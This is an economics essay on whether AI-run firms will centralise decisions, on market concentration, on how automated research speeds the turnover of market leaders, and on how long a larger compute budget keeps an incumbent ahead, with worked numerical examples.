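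In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let Claude make the main decisions for a small shop, which failed to make a profit. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of what they could do now. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes the first companies without human workers appearing in 2032 and doing badly, although AI management spreads quickly afterward.

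### Whether headquarters should make the decisions

A large firm has to get information from the people who have it to the people who decide. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to put into words. A shopkeeper, for example, knows things about the neighbourhood that a distant executive does not. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines what happens to this argument if AI can record local knowledge and process all of it centrally.

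The model has a headquarters and several local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. Whoever owns a café has more reason to invest effort in it, because the owner keeps the café if the partnership breaks down. If only the manager can know the local customers, the manager should own the café, since the café is worth nothing to headquarters without that knowledge. Once AI can transfer the knowledge to headquarters, headquarters may be the better owner because it can coordinate all the cafés.

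Headquarters also has to be able to handle the information. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

L > (N / K) × [1 + a × (N + 1) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process. When headquarters coordinates the cafés, the productivity of effort is multiplied by L. Without headquarters, a manager could obtain a fraction a of the value of their effort.

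Take a chain of 100 cafés in which coordination makes effort 1.5 times as productive and managers could obtain 20 percent of the value alone. If headquarters can process information from 50 cafés, the right-hand side is 2.4 and the condition fails. If AI lets it process all 100, the right-hand side falls to 1.2 and central ownership wins. (Central ownership can sometimes be better even when the condition fails.)

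In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to instruct each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to call in more staff. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. They predict that advanced AI will produce larger firms and more concentrated industries, but this evidence is about older information technology.

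The prediction about concentration also goes beyond the model, which has only one headquarters and so can't show how many chains will compete. It shows only whether a chain should control its cafés. Ten rival chains could all centralise their decisions without reducing the number of competitors.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local managers. In a franchise, the scarce skills in marketing and supply are often at headquarters, while a manual already covers much of what the local manager does. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect central control to prevail where local businesses depend heavily on each other.

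Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on an innovation task. That shows what AI adds to one person, but a small firm's competitors will have AI too. On Product Hunt, teams stayed ahead of solo founders at the top of the rankings. Goldfarb's reply also requires AI to be widely available, which is more likely if several developers keep competing and open-weight models remain legal and good.

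### Entrants can run the same machines

If money can buy talent directly, investors can buy it as well as incumbents. A venture capital fund could start a hundred AI-run companies without finding a hundred founders. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87 percent. But companies run by copies of the same AI may all make the same mistake, in which case the fund has in effect made one bet. An incumbent whose managers are all copies of its chief executive has the same weakness.

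Once everyone can buy excellent engineering, profits move to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity, certain minerals or customers' attention. Nvidia is an early example.

The rich may well own the factories and power stations, since these are capital too. But today's leading firms own very different assets from one another, so a shift to firms run entirely by AI could strengthen some and ruin others. A software company whose main asset was its engineers would lose value, while an electricity company might gain. Retailers and advertisers would have a further problem if AI replaced most paid work, because they depend on customers with wages to spend.

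### Bad incentives in a firm without employees

Large firms also lose their lead through bad decisions. Google invented the transformer but let OpenAI build the first hugely popular product on it. A start-up's staff often own shares and know that failure would end the company. Employees of a large firm may gain more by protecting a product that already makes money.

AI staff might remove some of the problems of bureaucracy, because they would have no careers to protect and could share information quickly. Large firms would gain most, since bureaucracy hampers them most. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it in a large automated firm.

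Arrow's replacement effect would remain even if every manager were an AI, because it comes from the existing profits that an innovation would replace, not from office politics. Automation might also make the firm harder for its owners to control. Patel points out that the AI executives would know everything about the business, while outside shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now.

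### Automated research and faster turnover

Cheaper research may shorten the time a firm stays ahead. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci study this in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), using a model where one firm at a time sells the best product. The leading firm keeps its monopoly until another firm makes a better product, and then earns nothing. Anyone can start a research firm, and firms enter until expected profit is zero. AI does a fixed share of research tasks, and people must do the rest. Every firm can buy AI at the same price.

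The value of being the leader in this model is

yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly rate of replacement)

With an interest rate of 5 percent and a replacement rate of 10 percent a year, a leading firm keeps its position for ten years on average, and that position is worth 6.7 years' profit. If automated research raises the replacement rate to 30 percent, the average falls to 3.3 years and the value to 2.9 years' profit.

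AI speeds up replacement by making discoveries more likely and attempts cheaper. In the main simulation, AI costs a fifth as much as labour, so automating half of the tasks cuts the cost of an attempt by 55 percent. At first, firms respond by trying more ambitious combinations of ideas. Once AI does about 80 percent of the tasks, they switch to smaller improvements, because an ambitious success would open up opportunities for rivals and might not stay profitable for long enough. With other parameter values, firms make this switch when AI does only 25 percent of the tasks.

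In this model, persistence falls while concentration stays at its maximum, since there is always exactly one seller. But much of that result follows from the model's assumptions. The incumbent only collects its profit until another firm replaces it, so it cannot use AI to defend itself. Suppliers of AI cannot favour a customer, hold back their best model or enter the market themselves, as real AI developers can. Bazzichi and colleagues list this as a limitation. People also always do some of the research in the model, so it does not describe a fully automated firm. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data.

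### How long a tenfold budget keeps a firm ahead

How long money protects a fully automated incumbent depends on how quickly compute gets cheaper, whether the incumbent keeps spending, and what customers want. Suppose quality depends only on compute, according to the rule

quality = compute^0.3

Ten times the compute then gives about twice the quality (10^0.3). This is a high estimate of rich firms' advantage, because even in security testing, ten times the tokens increased the number of steps that agents completed by at most 59 percent.

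An incumbent spends $100 million on its product and an entrant can afford $10 million, so the entrant's product is half as good. If the price of compute halves every year, the entrant can buy the incumbent's present quality for $10 million after

log₂(100 / 10) = 3.3 years

With a hundredfold difference in budgets, the wait is 6.6 years, only twice as long as with a tenfold difference. How fast prices fall matters more. If compute gets cheaper by 20 percent a year instead of 50, closing even the tenfold gap takes 10.3 years. Prices for a given level of AI ability have at least halved each year recently, but a shortage of chips or power could slow the decline.

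The incumbent will probably improve over those 3.3 years. The table sets the incumbent's present quality at 100 and assumes that both firms build a new product from scratch each year.

| Yearly spending | Quality now | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant spends $10 million | 50 | 76 | 115 |
| Incumbent stops spending | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Incumbent spends $100 million | 100 | 152 | 230 |
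| Incumbent doubles its budget every year | 100 | 230 | 528 |

If the incumbent keeps spending $100 million, the entrant's product improves just as fast but is always half as good. If the incumbent doubles its budget every year, the entrant falls further behind, although by the fourth year the incumbent is spending $1.6 billion.

Whether this matters depends on the customers. If a quality of 100 is good enough for them, the entrant can compete after 3.3 years whatever the incumbent does, and the incumbent's later spending earns it nothing. Many buyers of accounting software or photo editors may be like this.

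Other customers look for the most quality per dollar, as in John Sutton's model. An entrant with half the quality of a single incumbent can charge less and win a third of sales. The entrant sells nothing if it faces two or more equally good incumbents, because competition between them has already pushed prices too low for the entrant to compete profitably.

Some customers want only the best product. An investment fund, for example, gains little from a trading program that is always slightly slower than its rivals'. Waiting for cheaper compute does not help the entrant win these customers, because the incumbent's product improves at the same rate. The entrant has to find an investor who will match the incumbent's $100 million. If the incumbent's earlier work carries over from year to year, the entrant has to reproduce that too, but with compute prices halving every year, the total cost never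 exceeds $200 million.
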